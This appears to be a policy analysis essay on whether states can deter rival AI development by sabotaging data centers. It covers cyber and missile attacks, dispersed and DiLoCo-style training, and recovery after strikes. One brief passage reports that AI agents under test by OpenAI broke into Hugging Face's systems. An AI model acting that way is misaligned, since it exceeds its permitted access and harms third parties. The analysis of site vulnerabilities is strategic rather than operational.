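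*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an essay that mainly models missile strikes on AI hardware, calls cyberattacks on critical infrastructure "one-shot weapons" because each attack exposes a flaw that the victim can then fix. It makes the common prediction that after a few serious incidents, large companies will disconnect their most sensitive clusters from outside networks, separate their development teams and screen employees more carefully. These steps would help, but malware reached the control systems at Natanz even though they were not connected to the internet. Albright and colleagues thought it might have needed months to get there from infected personal computers. Isolation may delay attacks more reliably than it prevents them, and an attacker who needs months to prepare cannot easily respond to a sudden breakthrough.

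### Threatening something that has to stay secret

Covert tampering can delay a project without deterring anyone, because a deterrent works only when the target knows about it. A saboteur gains most when the tampering goes unnoticed, but hiding it better also weakens the deterrent. Developers who blame a failed run on bad luck will try again without having learned how far a rival is willing to go. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that states' readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge.

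A state would have trouble proving that it could disable a rival's AI project with a cyberattack. If it described its access to the rival's systems, the rival would learn what to repair, and if it kept the details secret, the rival might suspect a bluff. Nuclear powers could test a bomb without making the next one less effective, but a cyberattack often loses much of its value once the target has studied it.

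A state can announce that it is willing to sabotage a rival's AI project without revealing how it would do so. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends a similar approach to protecting American AI projects from theft and sabotage. It proposes a detailed, largely classified framework for officials and a short, deliberately less specific public declaration. The threats it discusses include economic sanctions, which a government can announce without weakening them. A declaration about sabotage would tell a rival that interference was possible but little about how much damage to expect.

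Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the prospect of sabotage can discourage developers even if they never learn who is behind it. But it lowers developers' estimate of their chances of success only in proportion to the damage they expect, and those who expect to lose a week or two at a time have little reason to give up.

The two authors also argue that deterrence can work through ambiguity. No rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said which attacks would bring a military response. They add that when other communication fails, early acts of escalation signal that someone has crossed a line. Attribution matters again here, because developers who find tampering in their data, but do not know which state was responsible or which activity provoked it, cannot tell what to stop doing or with whom to negotiate.

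The saboteur could solve this by telling the victim's government privately and denying everything in public. Judging by Stuxnet, this might suit both sides, because victims also have reasons to keep quiet. Iran's president admitted only to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges, and the head of its atomic agency said vigilance had prevented any harm, while the inspectors' data implied much more serious disruption. The attackers seem to have cared less about secrecy over time. Langner notes that they loosened their precautions during the campaign, and suggests that by 2009 they had come to see it as the first field experiment with a new kind of weapon. A private message would work as a threat, but it would also prompt the developers to look for the fault, which would shorten the delay.

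Cyberattacks are better suited to Hendrycks and Khoja's fallback aim of making a race more expensive than to stopping a project. Developers who expect tampering have to check their data, restrict access and investigate odd results, which slows research even when nobody is attacking. These precautions also help them find later tampering sooner, so the threat gradually reduces the damage that an actual attack could do.

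### AI-assisted attack and defense in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, the SANS Internet Storm Center published *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, which concluded that such attackers use familiar techniques but act with new speed and autonomy.

If that is right, defenders should already know much of what they need to do. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) finds that countermeasures exist for each class of attack on AI infrastructure it examines, but that operators have largely failed to adopt them. This favors the attacker for now and supports the proponents' complaint about lax security. It also means developers could improve their position considerably with existing countermeasures.

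Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, writes that for three decades defenders adapted to each new kind of attack, and that this depended on the gap between attackers and defenders staying small enough to close. AI may now make that gap too large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, however, see a possible advantage for defenders, because a leading AI project could assign so many AI systems to finding and fixing flaws that even a determined state would struggle to get in.

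The leading project would probably have better tools for defending itself. If China's lag on cyber tasks extends to the two states' private systems, a Chinese saboteur would face defenders with somewhat stronger AI than its own. The attack could still succeed, because the attacker needs only one neglected weakness and can choose when to use it.

More frequent break-ins would not necessarily cause more delay each time. An AI agent could find a way into a training cluster within hours, but the developers would still lose only the work done since their last sound checkpoint and the time spent finding the fault. AI would increase that loss only if it made tampering harder to notice, and it could equally help engineers notice it sooner. Past cyber conflict also gives little reason to expect crippling results. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare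 even in wars involving the states with the strongest cyber forces, and that severe harm to a chosen target seems difficult to achieve. Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit, timed its October 2022 attack on Ukraine's power infrastructure to coincide with a mass missile strike on Ukrainian cities.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if defenders pull ahead, a state could no longer tamper with a rival's project and would have to threaten it with missiles. They think deterrence based on missiles alone would be dangerously unstable.

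## Training and research spread over many sites

An attack on an AI project, whether by malware or missiles, disables only the compute it reaches. Wildeford and Delaney argue that this will be a shrinking part of the project. Cloud computing lets developers use chips in many places, decentralized training lets them train one model across distant data centers, and progress on algorithms doesn't depend on any particular building. If they are right, destroying any single site would not end the project.

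The defender of MAIM who commented beneath their essay accepts much of this. The defender claims that states can cripple projects "requiring vast centralization of compute" and lists dispersal among the attractive ways for a state to escape the regime. Both sides agree that dispersal would weaken MAIM, but they disagree about how far it has gone and how much it would disadvantage a developer in a close race.

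### Linked campuses, pooled computers and independent companies

A company can connect several of its data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cable and train one model on all of them. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across neighboring buildings, and Microsoft plans to connect large sites in different regions.

Small data centers and individual volunteers can also pool their chips over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a technical AI governance paper, treats this separately from company-owned networks. The difference matters to governments because a company's linked campuses are still large and few companies can afford them, while an internet project may have thousands of participants.

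A country can also have several independent developers, each with its own models, staff and data centers. This protects the country even if the developers' chips aren't connected. If the leading company is two months ahead of the runner-up, an attack that shuts the leader down for a year sets the country back only about two months, as long as the runner-up keeps working at the same pace. To cause a longer delay, the attacker has to attack the runner-up too. Abecassis's remark that different organizations operate the chips applies mainly to this case.

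Companies also rent computing from one another. The research organization Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data center that SpaceXAI owns. A rival that disabled a site might therefore hurt a project other than the one it meant to.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary training, each group of chips computes a gradient from its share of a batch of data. The gradient is a list of numbers used to adjust every weight in the model to reduce errors. The groups then average their gradients, update the weights and begin the next batch with identical copies of the model. This happens several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

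A gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so exchanging one moves a huge amount of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long this would take for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits a second, one exchange would take about eight days. The training run needs some 235,000 exchanges, so it would last about 5,000 years.

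A company that lays its own cable faces a much easier problem. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run for a model with 72 trillion weights, spread across 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The sites would take about five seconds to process each batch, and the plan allows a quarter of a second for the exchange that follows. A signal crosses the network in about 24 milliseconds, so distance uses up little of that quarter second.

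Capacity is the harder requirement. Neighboring sites would need a connection of 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and the training run would take at most 5% longer.

This arrangement spreads the chips out but still makes them work in step, so every site has to finish its share before any can go on. If an attacker strikes ten such sites, and each attack has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. One success interrupts the whole run until engineers reconfigure it without the missing site. Linking sites in this way makes a brief interruption more likely but a lasting stop less likely. Epoch AI's researchers also count the long cables as extra points of failure.

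### Exchanging updates less often

Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced a method in 2023 that lets sites work alone for long periods. They called it DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, up to several hundred, without contacting the others.
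3. Each site compares its weights with the starting weights to find its total change.
4. The sites average these changes and apply the result to the starting weights, usually adding some momentum, a push in the direction of earlier rounds.
5. Every site receives the new weights and the next round begins.

For example, suppose one weight starts a round at 1.00, and two sites finish with 0.90 and 0.94. The sites reduced the weight by 0.10 and 0.06, an average of 0.08, so simple averaging would set it to 0.92. Momentum would lower it further if earlier rounds had also reduced it.

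With 500 steps in a round, the sites exchange data 500 times less often, and the first experiments found only a small loss of performance. Performance drops because the copies drift apart while they train separately, and averaging them combines what they have learned more crudely than averaging gradients at every step. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), which looks for better ways to combine the copies, treats this as the method's central limitation.

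The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute, and that simply extending the trend to 10,000 participants would mean using six times as much compute for the same result. By the same rule, ten sites would need about 1.6 times as much. Unless the developer added chips, a 100-day run would then take nearly 160 days, a self-imposed delay of about two months. With an American lead of roughly four to seven months, that would be a lot of time to give up for protection against an attack that might never come.

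Later versions of DiLoCo may reduce the drawbacks of training over many sites. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues, so the sites spend less time waiting. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a central coordinator combines updates from whichever sites have reported, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and proceeds without the rest. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes another approach, in which participants accept approximate agreement instead of waiting for an exact average. In its experiments, communication failures disrupted training less, and the results were comparable or nearly identical to DiLoCo's.

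Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, tested their method against simulated breakdowns. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips has more than one failure a minute. Under these conditions, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work when training was split across eight decoupled groups, compared with 58% for conventional training that can drop broken sections and carry on. Models trained with the decoupled method, which had up to 9 billion weights, did about as well on standard tests as conventionally trained ones.

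That is hard to reconcile with a loss of a third of the compute at eight sites. Douillard and colleagues find that their method compares better with conventional training as models grow, which offers a partial explanation. But Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew of in 2025, has 2 trillion weights, more than 200 times as many as the largest model tested in their paper. It is still uncertain how much performance a frontier developer would give up, and whether dispersal is cheap depends heavily on that.

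The breakdowns in this test were also random, while an attacker would choose when and where to strike and would probably disable a whole site at once. A second experiment, reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), comes closer to this. Training continued after entire groups of chips were lost, and the groups rejoined when they came back. If one of eight equal groups were lost, training would continue at about seven eighths of its speed.

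### Reinforcement learning and automated research

Reinforcement learning, which follows the main stage of training, is easier to split across sites. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developers adjust the weights to favor what worked. Generating the attempts takes up most of the chips' time, and the attempts can run independently. Sites can also use a copy of the model that is two to five updates out of date, so they can keep working while the newest version is being sent.

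Prime Intellect, a company that organizes decentralized training, trained a model called INTELLECT-2 this way. More than 800 nodes (participating machines or groups of machines) across the internet contributed, and the network that generated the attempts used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights. The updates still ran on a central core, so an attacker who reached it could halt the learning. But the core is much smaller than the whole system, so it would be easier to replace or duplicate.

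Epoch AI expects a future 10-gigawatt project to use much of its compute for reinforcement learning and for generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by AI systems. Both are easier to divide among sites than the main stage of training. The researchers based their 23-site example on the main stage because it was the hardest case.

There is less evidence that automated research could be spread over many sites. Each copy of a finished model needs only enough chips to hold it, so thousands of automated researchers could work in many places and exchange results as text and code. Their experiments would be harder to spread out. A small test fits in one modest data center, but testing whether an idea still works at full scale takes something close to a full training run.

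This is a problem for the proponents, because recursion is the activity they most want to deter, and much of it could be easier to spread across sites than the training runs that came before it. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, that large training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage, but that if a dangerous capability needs only a little more training of an existing model, other states might get no early warning and have great difficulty preventing it.

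Proponents could reply that the speed of a recursion depends on total compute. A project running thousands of AI researchers and their experiments on leftover compute at scattered sites would probably progress slowly, and one seeking a decisive lead would want to use its largest sites as well.

### How far decentralized training has gone

The table lists the largest published runs that Epoch AI and Douillard describe. It gives compute in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps chips perform.

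| Run | Weights | Connection | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | Internet | 6 × 10²² operations |
| Protocol Model (Pluralis Research) | 8 billion | Internet | Between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | Internet | Between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations |
| Covenant72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | Internet | Still in training in December 2025 |
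| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect) | 32 billion | Internet | Reinforcement learning on more than 800 nodes |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (Google DeepMind) | 12 billion | Existing links between data centers | Four US regions |
| NVIDIA test, May 2025 | 340 billion | Link between two data centers | 1,000 km apart |

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest training runs of late 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4. The gap is larger for INTELLECT-1, at the bottom of the range, which used roughly 8,000 times less compute than Grok 4. The network behind Covenant72B was also about 300 times slower than the largest AI data centers.

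The compute used in decentralized training runs over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs in recent years. If both rates continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around 2031. Epoch AI also estimates that tighter compression could support a run with 64 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, and that overlapping communication with training could allow another fourfold increase. Together, these changes would bring a run to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, about a thirtieth of what Grok 4 used.

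The next obstacle is finding the chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins on people's home computers. At its peak, it could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly enough to train a frontier model of GPT-4's generation. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would buy an AI data center of about a gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. These comparisons suggest that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, which is too wide a range to support a firm conclusion.

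Internet projects matter less to MAIM than their rapid growth suggests. Epoch AI's analysis concludes that frontier companies are unlikely to train this way, because they can afford more efficient data centers. The volunteers' lag is therefore weak evidence of how well a leading company could spread a run across its own campuses. Google DeepMind's run across four regions is better evidence. It used connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which data centers can already get without building new networks, and finished more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed. NVIDIA's test used a much larger model but only two sites. Neither comes close to a frontier run that could lose several sites and continue.

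### Stopping a project and slowing it down

Suppose an attack on any one site has a 90% chance of disabling it, independent of the outcome at other sites. If the whole project is at one site, the attacker has a 90% chance of stopping it completely. If the project is divided equally among ten sites, the attacker has to disable all ten to stop it completely, and the chance of that is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

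On average, 10% of the compute survives in both cases. With one site, either all of it survives or none does. With ten sites, the attacker disables all of them 35% of the time, all but one 39% of the time, and all but two 19% of the time. Three or more sites survive about 7% of the time.

| Number of equal sites | Chance of a complete stop if each attack succeeds 90% of the time | Success rate needed at each site for a 90% chance of a complete stop |
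|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 96.5% |
| 10 | 35% | 99.0% |
| 23 | 9% | 99.5% |

In the earlier example of a state deciding whether to race, a rival that relied on denial had to ruin about 89% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. An attacker with these odds barely meets that threshold against a single site, and falls far short against ten if the project fails only when every site is stopped. These figures illustrate Abecassis's argument about coverage. As a project spreads over more sites, each attack must be more reliable, until hardly any method is reliable enough.

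Slowing the project is much easier. If one site in ten survives and the work can continue there, the project runs at a tenth of its speed. A project two weeks from completion would then need 20 weeks, a delay of about four months, or about as long as the lower estimates of the American lead. A project with a year of work left would need ten years, so its owners would do better to repair or replace the lost sites, and the delay would depend on how quickly they could do that.

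Wildeford and Delaney's argument is therefore strong against an attacker who needs a permanent stop and considerably weaker against one who needs only delay.

The calculation also assumes that the sites are equal in size, which favors the defender when the attacker can reach only some of them. An attacker able to attack five of ten equal sites would disable 45% of the compute on average. If the five largest sites held 80% of the chips, attacking those five would disable 72%. Spreading work over many sites protects a project only if the smaller sites hold a substantial share of the work.

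### When every site has the same flaw

The 35% figure depends on the attacks succeeding or failing independently. If all ten sites ran the same software and the attack relied on one flaw in it, the attack would work everywhere or nowhere. The chance of disabling all ten would then be 90%, the same as for a single site.

Real cases probably fall in between. Suppose that half the time the sites share a flaw, so that they all fail or all survive together, and half the time they fail independently. The chance of a complete stop is then about 62%. The chance that the attack disables nothing rises to 5%, from a negligible level with ten independent sites. Attackers who rely on a shared flaw therefore run a larger risk of disabling nothing while revealing what they tried to do.

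One company's linked campuses are likely to share training software, security practices and staff, and often the same make of chip. Independent companies share less, though they may buy from the same chip suppliers. Ten sites belonging to five companies may therefore be harder to disable by cyberattack than ten belonging to one. What the sites have in common matters less for a missile strike, but a strike on shared air defenses or power supplies could still expose or disable several sites at once.

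A developer can also vary the hardware across its sites. Decoupled DiLoCo can combine two generations of Google's chips, which run at different speeds, in one training run, and Douillard and colleagues found that the result matched a conventional synchronized run. They wanted to get more use out of older hardware, but mixing chips would also make training less vulnerable to a fault in any one type.

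Decentralized training does create a new way for sabotage to spread, because the sites combine their updates into a single model. Subtly corrupted updates from one site could therefore affect every copy, whereas physical damage stays at the site where it happens.

### Where frontier compute sits now

The simplest reply to Wildeford and Delaney is that little of this dispersal has happened at the frontier. Delaney makes this counterpoint himself in his later review, writing that compute is currently very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, with about 1,037 megawatts of operating capacity, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824. Each uses more power than the city of San Diego does on average.

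The largest sites are also growing fast. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Building on one campus lets companies avoid engineering long links and getting permits for cables between states. It also lets them use any training method, including future ones that might need constant communication between chips.

Yet these sites hold a small part of the world's AI chips. At the end of 2025 the largest had about 300,000 H100-equivalents (the number of NVIDIA H100 chips with the same computing power), under 2% of the world total of 15.7 million. According to Epoch AI's notes to *Largest AI Data Center*, all the sites in its data set together held 26% of global capacity in March 2026, or 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's researchers looked for the largest sites first, so they do not expect to have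 missed many bigger ones.

The other three quarters is divided among more than one country and project, and much of it is probably busy serving customers. But it explains how "few frontier datacenters" and Mazarr's hundreds of AI-related targets can both be accurate. Disabling the leading sites would remove the places best suited to the next record training run but leave most of the world's chips working, including some belonging to the attacked country.

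Even the number of sites is a little uncertain. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator, and a network may or may not connect them. One entry in the ranking can therefore be several separate installations, so an attacker facing ten entries may have to reach more than ten sites.

Growth of the largest sites can also add to the spread of capacity among smaller ones. If the record for capacity doubles every seven months, a site that set the record 14 months ago has about a quarter of the current leader's capacity, and four such sites together equal it. A reader commenting on Delaney's review argues that if better algorithms make training three times more efficient every year, a run that costs a billion dollars now would cost about $4 million in five years. The most advanced models might still need the largest sites,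 but if rivals fear a fixed level of capability, the number of sites that could reach it would keep rising.

Power shortages also push companies to spread their computing over several sites. Epoch AI's researchers note that utilities hesitate to build for a single very large customer, and that requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid can take over 55 months. They expect companies to prefer single sites up to about a gigawatt, and to use linked sites for projects above 10 gigawatts, each drawing between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. One project would then have roughly ten or twenty large sites. Each would still be hard to hide, but disabling all of them would be much harder than disabling one.

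This weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that protection makes a developer less competitive. A company that links campuses to get more electricity also gains some protection, for less than 1% of its construction costs. To get the full benefit, it would also need a training method that keeps going if a site is lost, and the evidence for those methods comes from models far smaller than frontier models.

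### Agreeing to keep compute in one place

If dispersal makes MAIM fail, states that want MAIM could agree not to disperse their compute. A commenter defending MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that states which value the stability of mutual vulnerability "might agree to centralize their compute anyways", even after technology no longer requires it. A state could perhaps impose some restrictions by threatening, for example, to sabotage any large underground data center while its rival is still building it. Other restrictions would need both sides to consent.

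Barnett and Scher cite two treaties as historical parallels: the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses that might have undermined nuclear deterrence, and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, under which the major naval powers destroyed existing ships. They suggest that states might similarly dismantle data centers and chip factories. This would lengthen the breakout time, the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level, and give others longer to respond. They think a regime built on threats of sabotage stays stable only while states can both see and reach one another's projects. Both conditions seem to hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

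A rule about data center locations would be hard to write, because cloud companies have ordinary reasons to build near their customers and can use the same chips to serve those customers one week and train a model the next. The agreement would have to cover where the smaller sites are, what they compute, and how they connect. Companies would also have to give up electricity that they could get only by building in several regions.

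States would also be tempted to cheat. If both sides concentrated their compute, a state with a hidden reserve of linked sites could survive an attack that crippled its rival. Neither could be confident of the other's compliance without intrusive inspections. Mazarr's alternative, in which both sides disperse and defend their projects, avoids that particular problem because neither has to stay exposed.

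Abecassis's red line on concentrating compute would give developers a reason to scatter their chips, the opposite of what defenders of MAIM want. His proposal works only if scattered chips cannot do the same job, and each improvement in low-communication training makes that assumption less safe. A limit on the total number of advanced chips, closer to what Barnett and Scher describe, would avoid this problem because a state could not evade it by spreading its chips over more sites.

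## Recovery after a data center is destroyed

If an attack destroys the site that held most of a project's compute, Wildeford and Delaney expect the developers to rebuild it or move their training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the supply of the chips they would need. If the work continues elsewhere, the delay in reaching the project's goal can be far shorter than the time the site is out of action.

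### What the project still has

Much of what an AI project needs is information, which survives if somebody kept a copy elsewhere. The table sorts a project's assets by what would probably happen to them.

| Asset | After the attack | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | Survive | A recent copy exists far from the site |
| Code, training data and test results | Survive | Same |
| Methods and know-how | Survive | The staff are safe |
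| Other clusters | Survive | The attack did not reach them |
| Chips on order | Arrive later | Suppliers can still deliver |
| Land, permits and grid connection | Often survive | The damage is mostly inside the buildings |
| Installed chips and network | Mostly lost | Some may be salvageable |
| Power and cooling equipment | Mostly lost | Same |
| Buildings | Lost or unsafe | A limited strike may spare some of them |

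Security teams have reason to keep few copies of the weights, because a spy could steal any of them. An encrypted copy stored offline, far from the data center, would address most of that concern.

Most researchers work in offices away from the data center, but the technicians who run it work inside. A missile strike could kill or injure the people who know the site best, and the company would need them for the repairs.

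### Moving the run to other chips

Moving the training run is quicker if enough chips are available. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, with 40 in its main cluster, 45 serving customers and 15 running experiments. An attack destroys the main cluster halfway through a 100-day training run. A recent checkpoint is safe, and engineers need two weeks to set up the run elsewhere. The delay then depends on how many of the remaining 60 units the developer gives to the run.

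| Compute moved to the run | Time to finish the second half | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 40 units | 50 days | 14 days |
| 20 units | 100 days | 64 days |
| 10 units | 200 days | 164 days |

These invented numbers show how widely the delay could vary. A developer willing to turn away more than half its customers loses two weeks. One that gives up only ten units loses over five months, which is about as long as the American lead by recent estimates. The example also assumes that the remaining chips can work together efficiently, which is uncertain if they are scattered over many sites.

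Few chips are probably idle while demand for AI is high, so the company would have to take most of the replacements from paying customers or its own researchers. Taking them from customers would reduce the revenue that helps buy new chips, and some of those customers would not return. A company racing for superintelligence might accept these losses, and a government could press other companies to lend capacity.

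A developer that rents its chips is in a weaker position. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists three users of that Memphis site: Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and the owner, SpaceXAI. If the site went offline, all three would need replacements at the same time, and SpaceXAI would probably serve itself first with its remaining capacity. But Epoch AI notes that a data center can run many jobs at once, so the loss would be spread across several companies, and none of them would necessarily lose a whole training run.

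### Rebuilding

A developer that can't find enough chips elsewhere has to wait for new chips, the electrical equipment to power them, and a building to house them.

Chips are the largest expense. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes to computing hardware. Supply may be less of an obstacle than the price suggests. Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI chips, given in the last section, rose from 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 20.2 million in March 2026. If the two figures are comparable, the world added about 4.5 million in roughly three months. Colossus 2 holds about 1.1 million, so three or four weeks of world output would replace them. But other buyers have already ordered that output, so the wait would depend on which of them gave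 up their orders.

Electrical equipment could take longer to replace. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, studied the vulnerability of American sites in a 2025 report. Many critical parts are on back order for several years, according to Perrigo's TIME article about the report, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Ordinary customers face that wait, but a company with several sites under construction could repair one with equipment intended for another, and a government could move a damaged site to the front of the line.

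Construction times vary a great deal. Among the American sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of work to a gigawatt of total power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The one-year figure was a projection for Colossus 2, which is still the fastest documented build of a site that size. Its first phases went as follows:

- Workers began clearing land beside an existing building at the end of February 2025.
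- By October 19, under eight months later, the site had 239 megawatts of computing power and about 278,000 H100-equivalents.
- In early April 2026, after 13 months, it had 490 megawatts and twice as many chips.
- By mid-June, after 15 and a half months, it had 946 megawatts and about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, at a cost of nearly $36 billion.

Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites SemiAnalysis's finding that the site reached 200 megawatts in six months, while other large training clusters took around 15. SemiAnalysis thought the site could reach a gigawatt three months later, but Epoch AI still estimated it at 239 megawatts in January 2026.

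Smaller sites can be built faster. The company, then called xAI, says it built the first Colossus in 122 days, according to the investment firm BOND. The site opened with about 100,000 H100-equivalents in a former factory, so the shell was already standing. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, to allow for installing and connecting the equipment.

Unlike a new project, a rebuilding project would already have a design, suppliers and perhaps a grid connection, which can take years to obtain. Newer chips could also make the replacement more powerful than the original. But workers would first have to clear debris and check damaged structures, possibly under threat of another strike.

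If the developers rebuilt in stages at the speed of Colossus 2, they would have a quarter of the new site's compute after eight months and half after 13. Even at that record pace, rebuilding would take longer than a four- to seven-month lead, so a project with no other site to use would lose that lead.

### How growth shortens the delay

Most projects could move their work to other data centers. The total compute they own is also growing fast, so destroying part of it returns them to the amount they had fairly recently.

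Suppose a project's compute grows *g*-fold each year, and an attack destroys a share *x* of it. The project is left with 1 − *x* of what it had. It last had that amount *t* years ago, where *g* multiplied by itself *t* times equals 1/(1 − *x*). Taking logarithms gives the setback in years:

*t* = ln(1/(1 − *x*)) / ln(*g*)

Pilz and colleagues (2025) compiled data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, according to their summary, which the website Human Progress reproduces. Growth has been faster since August 2024, with Epoch AI finding that the single-site record doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year.

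| Share of compute lost | Setback at 2.5-fold growth | Setback at 3.3-fold growth | Still behind after one year at 2.5-fold growth, if deliveries arrive as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 months | 1.1 months | 0.5 months |
| 25% | 3.8 months | 2.9 months | 1.4 months |
| 50% | 9.1 months | 7.0 months | 2.9 months |
| 75% | 18.2 months | 14.0 months | 4.7 months |
| 90% | 30.2 months | 23.3 months | 5.8 months |

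Losing half its computing capacity sets a project back about nine months, and losing a quarter sets it back about four. Whether it stays that far behind depends on how many chips it buys afterwards. If it buys in proportion to what it has left, it grows at the old rate from a lower base and the delay never shrinks. If it receives every chip it had planned to buy, it catches up quickly. For example, if a project planned to grow from 100 units to 250 in a year, and it loses 50 at the start but still receives the 150 new units, it ends the year with 200, a level it would otherwise have reached about three months earlier. During that year it does roughly 30% less computing than planned.

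A commercial company would probably fall between these cases, because losing half its chips would cut the revenue that pays for new ones. A government that considered the project vital could keep ordering chips at the same rate, or even order more.

The same formula gives the share of compute an attacker has to destroy to cause a given delay. At 2.5-fold annual growth, setting a project back by four months requires destroying 26% of its compute, and seven months requires 41%. Destroying that much would be hard if the country pooled its resources. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States owned about 75% of the computing power in their data. If that share held for the March 2026 total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the United States would own around 15 million. Losing a site the size of Colossus 2 would then remove about 7% of the country's compute and set it back by one month.

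Even disabling every site in Epoch AI's data set, which together held 5.2 million, would remove about a third of the American total and set the United States back about five months. These estimates slightly overstate the damage, since some of the sites are in other countries.

A single company is much more exposed, because one campus may hold half its chips. The formula also treats all compute as interchangeable. If only the largest sites can host the next record training run, losing them delays that run by more than the formula predicts from their share of total compute.

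Better algorithms, by contrast, would shorten the delay. If they made training three times more efficient every year, as a commenter on Delaney's review supposed, and the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold, the effective compute available for training would grow 7.5-fold. Losing half the chips would then set a project back about four months instead of nine. But researchers need chips to find better algorithms, so an attack would slow that progress too, and the true delay is probably between four and nine months.

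The growth rate could also be lower than 2.5. The power needs of the leading supercomputers doubled each year in the data of Pilz and colleagues. If electricity limited growth, a project that lost half its capacity would need a full year to recover.

All these figures assume that chips and equipment keep arriving and that nobody attacks the supply. If deliveries stop for six months and growth then resumes at the old rate, the project falls another six months behind. A project that had also lost half its compute would be about 15 months behind in total.

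### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026 provided direct evidence of how long a data center stays offline after a strike. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. In early March, its drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported on March 3 that Amazon already expected a prolonged recovery.

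At the end of April, Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) listed 37 disrupted services in the Emirates. On September 15, Amazon announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). In late October, more than seven months after the first strikes, Amazon had still not restored service in Bahrain and parts of the Emirates, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). The company said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

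Little of the computing equipment seems to have taken a direct hit. In the worst-damaged building, the strike put 14 racks of servers out of operation and affected five more, according to an internal Amazon document that Business Insider obtained and the Czech site Centrum.cz cites in *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*. The other problems came from structural damage, failed cooling, and water from the fire-suppression systems. Engineers had to dry the rooms, replace electrical and cooling equipment, and arrange safe access with the authorities before customers could return.

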